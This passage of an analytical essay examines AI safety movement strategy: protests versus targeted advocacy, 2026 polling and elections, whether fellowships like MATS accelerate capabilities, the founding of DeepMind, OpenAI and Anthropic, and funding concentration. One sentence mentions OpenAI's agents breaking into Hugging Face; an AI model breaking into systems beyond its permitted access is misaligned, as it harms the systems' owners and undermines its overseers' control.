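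- It would make real support look fake. Politicians take angry callers seriously because they assume that many other voters feel the same, but not if they learn that AI safety donors organised the calls.
- The experts would be blamed for its worst moments. Radical campaigners can help moderate ones if the public can tell them apart, but shared funders make that hard. An attack on Altman's home in April 2026 made this worry more serious.

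The risk of takeover seems real. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides already struggle to agree on how much water data centres use. But Leicht's first objection is partly to bad demands. A demand such as "Independent experts must be able to test powerful models before release" would still make sense after many changes in technology, although it is harder to turn into a slogan.

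The evidence on radical campaigners is mixed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, pointed to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked this, but based on its research, her group credits the protests with making home insulation a much bigger issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. She also warned that violence can bring down a whole movement.

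A mass movement may also take too long to succeed. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular support with work in Parliament. That campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to Parliament's ban on the trade in 1807. If the critical period for AI comes in the early 2030s, a movement that starts now has perhaps a quarter of that time.

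Leicht proposes narrow groups that each speak for real people with one concern, such as artists worried about copyright. He admires Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. His proposal is closer to McCoy's coalition than their dispute suggests. The main difference is that Leicht doesn't want such groups to be identified mainly with AI safety. Avoiding that label would protect them from guilt by association, but if AI safety donors pay for them and say little about it, a journalist could write another story like the one about Horizon, so the donors should disclose what they fund from the start.

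### Who turned up, and what the polls say

Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office at the San Francisco protest in March. More than six times the upper figure signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI company employees that summer, though signing a statement takes much less effort than spending a Saturday at a protest. The protesters were mostly men and nearly all white. One of their demands, that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did too, may be sensible policy but is hard to turn into a slogan.

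The protest supports McCoy's view that talk of extinction alone will not draw a large crowd. But one protest is weak evidence about what a movement could achieve, and this one came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the November 2026 elections, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres. Those campaigns support Leicht's view, because they mobilised far more people than the protest did, for a cause that does little to reduce the risk of extinction if the company builds somewhere else.

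Poll results on extinction depend on how the question is asked. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some of that difference may reflect the summer's events, but people can also be concerned about something they would rank last. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

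The AI harm that people fear most is probably damage to the political process, which is on neither Sherman's list nor Leicht's. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey that asked Americans in spring 2026 about many kinds of fear. AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI replacing people at work was lower, though still in the top 25. This ranking fits McCoy's argument about unchecked power better than it fits a campaign mostly about jobs.

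By October, loss of control was no longer a fringe worry. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Campaigners may therefore have less need to approach loss of control through other issues than Sherman thought in the spring.

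More people also support slowing AI development than stopping it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. PauseAI US says that a pause on human-level AI is broadly popular. In this poll, a slowdown was broadly popular, but only a large minority supported a full stop.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

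Public opinion on AI is moving toward a partisan split, though the issue does not yet belong to either party. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans more about economic growth and competition with China. Most people in both parties wanted human control and protection for workers, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

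The November elections may change that. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe how Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republicans. Several of the winners see their victories as a mandate to act against the AI industry. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, mentioned the risk of human extinction and took a jab at billionaires with bunkers. So a popular campaign against the industry does not have to stop talking about extinction, as Leicht feared it would, but extinction could become something only Democrats talk about.

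That would be a serious problem under a Republican president who can veto laws. A commenter on Transformer's article warned that a purely left-wing movement would never influence the Trump administration, and thought arguments about work and survival could win over populist conservatives if made in their own terms. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* offers a useful rule for keeping them: AI safety can't avoid political fights over computing power, licences or treaties, but it should stay out of "hobby politics", such as immigration or the Middle East, because every opinion on these subjects makes it less credible to people who would otherwise agree.

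The rule is harder to apply to McCoy's coalition. Local opposition to data centres comes from both parties, so an alliance on that issue may be fairly safe, but an alliance on environmental policy in general would probably lose more Republicans than it gained.

### What has actually moved legislators?

Members of Congress want to know how many people will change their vote over an issue, which a poll of support doesn't measure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In a hypothetical district with 400,000 voters, that would be 344,000 people. If only 2% of them would change their vote over the issue, that would be 6,880 votes, which could decide a close race but would hardly matter in a safe seat.

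It is unclear how many people base their vote on AI. Just before the midterms, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) said that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. An exit poll then found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. People tend to say an issue matters when a pollster asks about it, and this question also included data centres, which can affect household electricity bills.

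The election results don't settle the question. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races called by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine. But most of that money came from the crypto industry, and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, so some of those candidates would have lost anyway. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

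Some politicians seem to follow voters rather than donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

The clearest victory in Congress came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached Republicans through the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks that the opposition worked because it looked genuine, and that PauseAI played a tiny part in comparison. Many governors and state attorneys general also objected to losing their powers. The vote is good evidence that broad public feeling can stop legislation, but it doesn't show much about whether a movement that AI safety groups build on purpose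 could do the same.

The best specific claim that quiet influence works comes from Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. The Washington Examiner quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. He was well placed to know, but he was also describing his own organisation's success. The action may have been Biden's AI order, which came out that month and which Trump has since revoked.

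Neither strategy has yet produced a federal law on the safety of the most powerful AI systems. Voters have so far been better at stopping things than at getting laws passed, which is harder because a bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. To pass one, supporters would need public pressure in states that elect Republicans, and people in both parties' offices who already know what the bill should say. The community has spent years training people for those offices but has hardly begun to build public pressure in those states. It would be wise to fund that work openly and let people from those states lead it.

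## Does recruiting for AI safety also speed up AI development?

Someone who can train a large language model and work out why it misbehaves is useful to a safety organisation, and just as useful to a company that wants to build a more powerful model. Recruiting for AI safety could speed up AI development in at least four ways:

- Recruits may take up capabilities work, either straight away or after a few years in safety.
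- Safety research may make AI products better, which brings in customers and money.
- Warnings about how powerful AI could become may persuade founders and investors to build it.
- People who worry about AI may start AI companies, hoping to be more careful than their rivals.

Most of the numbers in this debate are about recruits who take up capabilities work, because only they are easy to count. The founders of AI companies have probably done far more to speed up AI development.

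### Ten to one or seven to one?

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* worried that community building sends people into capabilities work. Another replied with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 10,500:1,500, or 7:1, even though half of the recruits are making AI more powerful.

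Whether that counts as progress depends on what safety needs. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once people have done 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers this takes ten years, and 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work in that time. With the recruits it takes about nine and a half years, but the 1,500 safety researchers do about 14,300 researcher-years. If all that matters is how much safety research gets done before AI becomes dangerous, the ratio is the right measure, and the programme has helped a lot.

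But the same reasoning would approve of a much worse programme. If 900 recruits went into capabilities and only 100 into safety, the ratio would still improve slightly, to 9.9:1, and total safety research would rise by about 1%. The danger would arrive ten months sooner. More researchers can't make up for those ten months if the work is getting a treaty signed or a law through Congress. (The model exaggerates the loss, because AI development also depends on chips and electricity, so 9% more researchers would not make it 9% faster.)

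A more general test asks how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets. If that number is *k*, a programme does more good than harm when

safety placements × *k* > capabilities placements

The programme with 500 of each passes if *k* is more than 1, and the one with 900 and 100 passes only if *k* is more than 9. The ratio argument amounts to assuming that *k* equals the present ratio, here 10, regardless of what safety researchers achieve.

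In May 2023, MATS put *k* at 5 to 10 for the median researcher of each kind. It argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation", and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. In the comments on Bergal's essay, someone writing for MATS, apparently its director Ryan Kidd, now puts *k* closer to 100, though he doesn't think 10 is crazy. The estimate rose tenfold with no published calculation behind it, which suggests that these figures are guesses. MATS also has an interest in a high estimate, because a higher *k* makes its work look better.

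The median capabilities researcher may also be the wrong comparison. MATS selects very able people, and those who go into capabilities work may well end up at a leading AI company. There they could speed up AI development far more than someone who makes image generators, so their *k* would be lower.

### Where MATS alumni went

The same comment reports that, in MATS's long-term career data, eight alumni have safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job. The ratio was much higher in the programme's 2024 alumni survey, where 56 respondents did safety research, either employed or independently, and only one (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

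MATS does not appear to have published the data behind the 8:1, but several things could explain the gap:

- The survey's statistics left out late answers. MATS lists three alumni who described their work as capabilities, two of whom replied too late to be counted. Adding just those two would change 56:1 to about 19:1.
- More than half of the alumni never replied. Someone who has left safety for a capabilities job has less reason to fill in a survey from a safety programme.
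- The survey counted independent researchers, while the 8:1 is about jobs. Leaving them out gives 35:1.
- The survey covered only the first four cohorts, and did so in 2024. Alumni have changed jobs since, and later cohorts graduated into a bigger AI industry.

Two of the three alumni on the list worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from a huge amount of text and gains much of its basic ability. One of the two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining", which makes that person hard to classify. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, and hardly seems to belong on the list.

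The 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities work is probably closer to the truth than the 1.4% figure. MATS has said in different places that about 80% or 75% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. At 8:1, that would mean 9 or 10% work in capabilities, or a little over 40 of the 446 alumni it had in January 2026, which is roughly five per cohort. In 2023, MATS thought it very unlikely that even one to five people per cohort would become capabilities researchers.

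An outsider's quick count gives a lower figure. Of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, about 4.5% were at leading AI companies in jobs that were not explicitly on safety teams. Several of those fellowships train policy researchers or journalists, who are less likely to end up building models.

MATS could answer much of this question itself. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will track what alumni do and estimate how much difference MATS made.

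### How much does the 8:1 prove?

At 8:1, MATS passes the test if *k* is more than one eighth. However, the calculation should include only people whose careers the programme changed. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway, since the typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. If so, MATS added few people to capabilities work and may have drawn some away from it. But some of its safety researchers would also have gone into safety work without it.

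The table shows how large *k* must be for a programme with an 8:1 ratio to break even.

| Safety placements due to the programme | 10% of capabilities placements due to it | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 0.63 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

Only the bottom right-hand figure reaches MATS's 2023 estimate of 5 to 10, and that figure applies only if the programme causes all of the harm and almost none of the good. Anyone who roughly accepts that estimate therefore has little reason to worry about ordinary placements. But no realistic ratio will reassure people who think most safety research achieves nothing, because they will put *k* near zero.

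MATS also tries to deter people who just want to work in AI. As of 2023, it paid much less than an industry internship, asked applicants serious questions about AI safety and advertised mainly in places where people already discussed it. That probably helped, but people who care about safety may also want to work at an AI company. MATS reported that most fellows in its spring 2024 extension were aiming for a leading AI company, though it found no clear case of a fellow who had joined one. By 2025, MATS was advertising that more than 200 alumni were at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as METR, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute.

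A few trained people who move into capabilities work may even do some good there. One commenter thought capabilities researchers who understand safety would be a little more likely to change their minds in response to new evidence, although they might also use safety ideas to build stronger models. Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" probably did not work on safety, which is some evidence that having sympathetic people throughout a company helps.

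### When safety research improves the product

A researcher can stay on a safety team and still speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including some of the best-known people in AI safety, published an influential version of this method. They wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI used it to make its language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, relied on the same method.

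This looks like a serious case of safety research helping to start a race, although companies had strong reasons to make chatbots follow instructions and would have found some way to do it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well at the time. He also thought that without the work, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realized what the models could do. He was defending his own research, but both points are reasonable. Without the work, a delay of several months seems more likely than one of several years.

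A commenter on Bergal's essay worried that a safety method may make today's models behave well enough to sell without working on models much smarter than people. And if companies always release systems slightly more powerful than their safety methods can handle, every improvement in those methods will lead them to release something stronger. On this view, *k* could be negative for some safety researchers, because their work speeds up AI and doesn't help when it matters most. The commenter no longer believes the most extreme version of this, but knows people who do.

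Safety and capabilities research may become even harder to tell apart. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the field's money and staff now supports a plan to build AI systems that speed up safety research more than capabilities research. A system that can design and run good safety experiments could probably run capabilities experiments too, so the plan depends on what companies use such systems for.

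### How three companies began

The earliest example is DeepMind. According to *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, a 2021 article in The New York Times, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and they founded the company that autumn with money from Thiel's firm. They already wanted to build human-level AI, and Yudkowsky gave them access to one of the few investors who would take the idea seriously. Without him, they might have started later or with less money. But neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin in 2012, and large technology companies then competed to hire people who could build them. DeepMind, or a company like it, would probably have found funding by then.

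The warnings led more directly to OpenAI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a May 2015 email, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be better if someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, did it first. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, though he may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop.

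Open Philanthropy pledged OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. This was a large part of OpenAI's early money, as OpenAI has put total donations to its non-profit at about $130 million. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019. If OpenAI had never existed, Google would still have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT, but had not released it to the general public. The technology would have arrived anyway, but the race to sell it might have started a year or more later.

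Anthropic is the AI company that has benefited most from the community's money. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led its first funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent EA donor, led the second, of $580 million. Other investors might not have put that much into a new company with no product.

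Anthropic's founders would probably have gone on building large models elsewhere, so at first the company's main effect was to add a competitor. Anthropic says it trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. The company therefore didn't start the chatbot race, but it joined within months of ChatGPT's release and became one of the leaders.

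OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted to do better than OpenAI. Each time, people who feared a careless developer started another one, which gave the next group one more company to distrust. Recruiting more people who worry about AI could lead to more companies started for the same reason, even if none of the recruits means to speed up AI development.

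Placement ratios don't capture the effect of an alumnus who founds a company that advances capabilities. If 80% of MATS's 446 alumni work in safety, and the ratio of safety to capabilities placements is 8:1, about 357 are in safety and 45 in capabilities. MATS would then break even if each safety researcher offset about 0.13 capabilities researchers (*k* = 0.13). If one alumnus founded a company that did as much for capabilities as 2,000 extra researchers, the break-even *k* would rise to 5.7, which is within MATS's own 2023 estimate.

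### Counting the benefits too

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in 2023, when his team closed the Lightcone offices in Berkeley, that AI safety ideas and the EA and rationalist communities had played a substantial part in the founding of all three companies, and that this had probably brought advanced AI quite a lot closer. He would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though he was very uncertain. He also thought Anthropic's plan depended on trust in its leaders, because without that trust the company was just one more competitor in an arms race.

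In the comments on Bergal's essay, another commenter went further, arguing that community building has probably done much more harm than good so far if the three companies count as its results. Habryka thought this "pretty plausible" but not obvious. He wrote that anyone who blames the community for the companies must also credit it with a long public record of taking the risks seriously, and with being one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI development.

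Bergal agrees with Habryka about how to weigh the movement's benefits and harms, but is more confident about the result. She thinks the world would be worse off without the movement. She argues that without the acceleration, people would have gained little useful time and would have faced the risks with less understanding of them.

Any assessment of recruiting has to count both its harms and its benefits. Blaming a student group for OpenAI while giving it no credit for the safety researchers who came out of the same network would be inconsistent. But the harms and benefits also affect each other. An extra year before advanced AI is worth far more if over a thousand people are preparing for it than if nobody is. The more useful the safety field is, the more is lost when its own members speed up AI development. So Bergal may be right that the world is better off with the movement, but it could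 have been better off still with the same movement and no Anthropic or OpenAI.

Bergal's argument about the future is more convincing. AI now attracts so much money and attention from people with no interest in catastrophic risk that one more engineer or warning will hardly change its speed. She thinks most programmes add far more to safety than to capabilities. *AI safety undervalues founders* adds that limiting the safety field's growth has not slowed AI companies. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality, and leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year.

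### Mechanize

Mechanize is a more recent test of Bergal's view. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do human jobs, with the goal of automating the whole economy. Its founders did not present it as a safety project. They argue that full automation will come no matter who builds it and will bring great benefits.

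Other businesses sell similar training environments, and AI companies also make their own, so Mechanize has probably done little so far to speed up AI by itself. That fits Bergal's claim that new acceleration matters less than it used to.

Still, the case shows how a safety funder can pay for expertise without controlling what people do with it. Knowing which abilities AI systems lack helps people forecast risks, but it also helps developers decide what to train next. Epoch's research is public and has helped policymakers and safety researchers too, so it would be unfair to judge the grants by one start-up. But three people leaving to found a company would make up less than 0.5% of the 647 alumni in the outsider's count, and a placement survey would not show that they mattered more than three ordinary engineers.

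### Should people work at AI companies at all?

80,000 Hours lists jobs at AI companies on its job board. In 2023, a critic complained to its staff that some of these had little to do with safety, including an IT support job at OpenAI and a job at Anthropic testing product ideas. 80,000 Hours described the listings as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, and did not warn readers about either company's record. It removed one software engineering job that turned out to look more like capabilities work. The critic was not satisfied and published the complaint about nine months later.

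80,000 Hours replied that working at a leading AI company, even in a job unrelated to safety, could be the best step for some of its readers because they could gain skills and connections there. Its longer article told readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. The critic answered that many people go straight from the job board to the application without reading the article. That complaint was fair, and a one-sentence warning beside each listing would have mostly resolved it.

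It is harder to say whether filling a job does any harm if someone else would have taken it anyway. If OpenAI can easily hire another IT engineer, an EA who turns the job down achieves almost nothing. The critic objected to judging each decision separately, arguing that if the whole community stopped recommending such jobs, the companies would lose recruits and some of their good reputation, and the public would hear a clear objection. Another commenter thought that a recommendation from an organisation known for doing good improves the employer's reputation.

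When a job is easy to fill, the person who takes it mostly displaces another candidate, so they do little harm and little direct good, and the main reason to take the job is to gain skills. Engineers who are hard to replace could do considerable harm and also gain considerable skills. The effect on a company's reputation is harder to judge, though a single job board can't do much for a company that is already in the news every day.

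People have also argued about whether to shun those who work on AI capabilities. One EA Forum user proposed it, asking why people who thought the work was terribly harmful still treated those who did it as ordinary friends. Others replied that capabilities jobs were the best training for safety work and that shunning would only drive people away. The user doubted that most people in these jobs ever moved on to safety work. Four years later, one of those who had opposed shunning wrote that the user had been closer to the truth, but that everyone should first have asked whether the two kinds of work could be clearly separated.

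### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025. There he helps design the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. His defence of the move is unusual because he believes AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might cause this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose this risk, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them from building superintelligence for now.

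His main reason for joining is that it might be the best way for him to help, though he isn't confident of this and partly wants to find out by trying it. An AI company can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence of that danger and support regulation. It seems to him that the world today would be worse without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks the company's overall effect doesn't settle whether he should work there, because one person can do good inside an organisation that does harm.

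Some people would rather Carlsmith worked on slowing AI down from outside AI companies. He supports slowing down, but says that someone has to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that people inside companies can also help with restraint.

He takes several other objections seriously:

- Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent, and he is adding to the problem. He accepts this as a cost.
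- His salary and shares could distort his judgement. He plans to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave.
- He might speak less freely. He agreed with Anthropic that he needs approval only for writing about his work there, but expects some informal pressure too.
- People may take his move as a sign that Anthropic is safe. He published his reasons partly to prevent that.

The essay is honest about the risks, and an outsider may well be able to do much less than he can in his job. But whether today's world would be better without Anthropic is a different question from whether founding it was a good idea. Its rivals may be moving faster because it exists, and some of that pressure would remain if it closed tomorrow. His work also helps give the model good judgement and an appealing character, which make it both safer and easier to sell.

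Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may need to drop out of the race by itself, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter wondered whether investors would then replace Dario Amodei. Another believed that an independent trust controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules first. So an employee who joins on the assumption that the company will stop when it should is also assuming that its shareholders would let it.

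### Habryka's test

Habryka doubts that all community building should be judged together, because he thinks some of it is very good and some very bad, and that the bad kind destroys what the good kind has built. When another commenter asked how to tell them apart, he suggested a rough test based on the incentives people face where a programme places them. He thinks a programme is likely to do harm if it mostly moves people into places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and likely to do good if their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on and to be accurate about it.

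This test is a better guide than job titles. An evaluator at METR would pass, and so would a journalist who covers AI carefully. A safety researcher at an AI company might not, whatever her job description, because her employer needs to keep releasing better models. The test is also stricter than it looks. Carlsmith would probably fail it, and so might a fellow in a senator's office, where accuracy often matters less than winning. Habryka called the test a short version of a more complicated judgement. He runs a forum that he would presumably say passes. The counter-argument is that if everyone who passed stayed out of AI companies, people who had never worried about the companies' decisions would be making them.

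Bergal also wants people to judge programmes one by one, so she and Habryka could agree on much of this in practice. A programme can influence its alumni's careers through its choice of mentors. By 2024, MATS's mentors included several safety researchers at leading AI companies, and its alumni rated the experienced mentors most highly. A fellow who spends three months with a mentor from Anthropic will naturally think of applying there. If MATS wants fewer of its alumni to end up on pretraining teams, it could recruit more mentors from governments, universities and independent evaluators, and publish where each mentor's fellows are working two years later.

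## What does fast growth do to a field's judgement and conduct?

Habryka had seen incentives change firsthand, because he ran an office. In August 2021 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. The research group FAR.AI and two other organisations had their main offices there, and many MATS fellows came for two and a half months. About 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. Rent was about $70,000 a month, and food and drink cost about half that. Lightcone also rented a second floor for five or six months. Habryka guessed that the total cost was about $3 million, or roughly $5,500 per user.

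In January 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told members that Lightcone's offices would close that March. Habryka had assumed that the people around him were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so anything that helped them grow was good. He had doubted this for a while, and he doubted it much more after the collapse of FTX, whose foundation had helped fund Lightcone. He could no longer justify helping the whole network grow more or less indiscriminately when he thought it might be harming the world.

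Lightcone had some ordinary reasons for closing the offices. It had bought a run-down hotel nearby, and running two sites took a lot of staff time. Pace also found an office hard to experiment with, because the hosts mostly promise people a desk and then keep out of their way. Few new projects came out of the offices, except between people who had already known each other for a long time. Lightcone might well have closed the offices for these reasons alone, so the closure is weak evidence that the field had gone wrong. The two men's descriptions of what they saw there are more useful.

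### What money and status changed

Pace saw more careerism. Few people join a field for the salary when it has little money, but by 2022 AI safety could offer an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant colleagues. One person at the office told Pace that it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer cared about a piece of research or was trying to work out what got rewarded, because the questions sounded the same either way. Someone else arrived looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", a phrase they had picked up from a colleague, but knew little about Yudkowsky.

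Growth can lower the share of sincere people in a field even if nobody becomes less sincere. Suppose a field has 90 people who care about the problem and 10 who mainly want a career, and it grows to 300 who care and 200 who mainly want a career. The share who are sincere has fallen from 90% to 60%, but more than three times as many sincere people now work on the problem. A long-standing member who judges the field by the people she meets will think it has got worse, while a funder who counts useful work may think it has never been better. However, a grantmaker who keeps handing out money on trust will now make expensive mistakes.

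Habryka worried more about inner circles. Lightcone admitted people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing with the wider network, such as those with a major funder or a large readership. Pace said this kind of standing dominated his choices in the final year. A desk then became a sign of status, which gave people another reason to want one. Habryka felt strong pressure to keep out people who were interesting but a little awkward, and he gave in, which he later thought was probably a terrible mistake. Although he ran the building, he also worried about being left out of important circles himself.

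There was also pressure to avoid embarrassment. Several influential people asked Habryka to delete posts on LessWrong or threaten their writers. The topics included how little OpenAI seemed to care about making AI safe and the use of gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) against malaria. None of the people who complained had first argued their case in a comment. Habryka thought members would have discussed most of these ideas openly seven years earlier. He partly blamed himself because he had made LessWrong look more respectable, which attracts requests to behave respectably.

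His last complaint was that many people who were supposedly researching how to make AI safe were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. A paper written for that purpose may impress a machine learning professor without helping anyone learn how to control a dangerous system. Colleagues then argue about whether the paper is good for the field's image and spend less time checking whether it is true.

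Habryka was also suspicious of his own motives. He wrote that some of his concern might be the usual sense of losing a familiar place as it becomes more professional, and that people who feel this often invent fancy reasons for it. He also felt personally threatened by the growing demand for advanced machine learning skills. One critic, who was a philosopher at Oxford in EA's early days, pointed out that the older rationalist groups were an odd standard of good health, since they had few clear achievements of their own and several cult-like episodes, or at least accusations of them.

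### One large funder

A newcomer who wants to know what the field rewards will look at who funds it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the funding platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November, gives the following estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
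| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%. By a standard measure of concentration, funding is as concentrated as it would be with 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. The measure is 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares.

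The real change is probably smaller. The list counts some money twice, and Coefficient's billion also covers other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation has not yet published its AI safety grants, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so relying on it for independence is awkward. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, though other people recommend where it goes.

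Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, proposes a better test than counting funders. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), he asks whether anyone could replace an organisation's main funder if it left, and thinks the answer is often no. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars admits he would benefit if donors spread their money around, but his account seems plausible. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Five of the seven smaller funders expect to give less than that in total for the whole year. FAR.AI looks less exposed, since its backers in 2025 also included Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

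A dominant funder can narrow opinion without asking anyone to be quiet. Habryka has argued that Coefficient, under its old name, stopped supporting people who might say something embarrassing, and that grantees worked this out by watching who lost money. Another critic complained of a culture in which people always checked with others before speaking. A defender thought the explanation was more mundane, and that Coefficient had only two grantmakers for technical safety at the time and funded few technical projects of any kind. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because there is no record of the projects that nobody dared to propose.

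More funders would help unusual projects, but also harmful ones. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of seeing the value of a strange but excellent project, and a 10% chance of backing a dangerous one by mistake. If five funders decide independently, the excellent project has an 83% chance of finding a backer and the dangerous one has a 41% chance. Lewars thinks that a handful of funders who share their assessments can avoid most of the danger. He may be right, but the more they share, the more alike their decisions will become.

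Habryka has joined the attempt to spread funding decisions among more people. In July 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, in which evaluators advise several donors on how to divide their money. Manifund reports that the project expects to grant about $45 million in its first round and that Moskovitz is among the donors. The 15 evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. People whom Coefficient would not fund can now apply elsewhere, but many of the evaluators come from the same rationalist circles, so outsiders may find them no easier to convince.

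### Why friends make worse committees

Friends are quick to work with. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a "random person from the internet". The trouble is that friends tend to make the same mistakes. The social scientist Scott Page has a simple result about this, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem. If several people each guess a number, then

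(group's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each guess's distance from the group's mean)²

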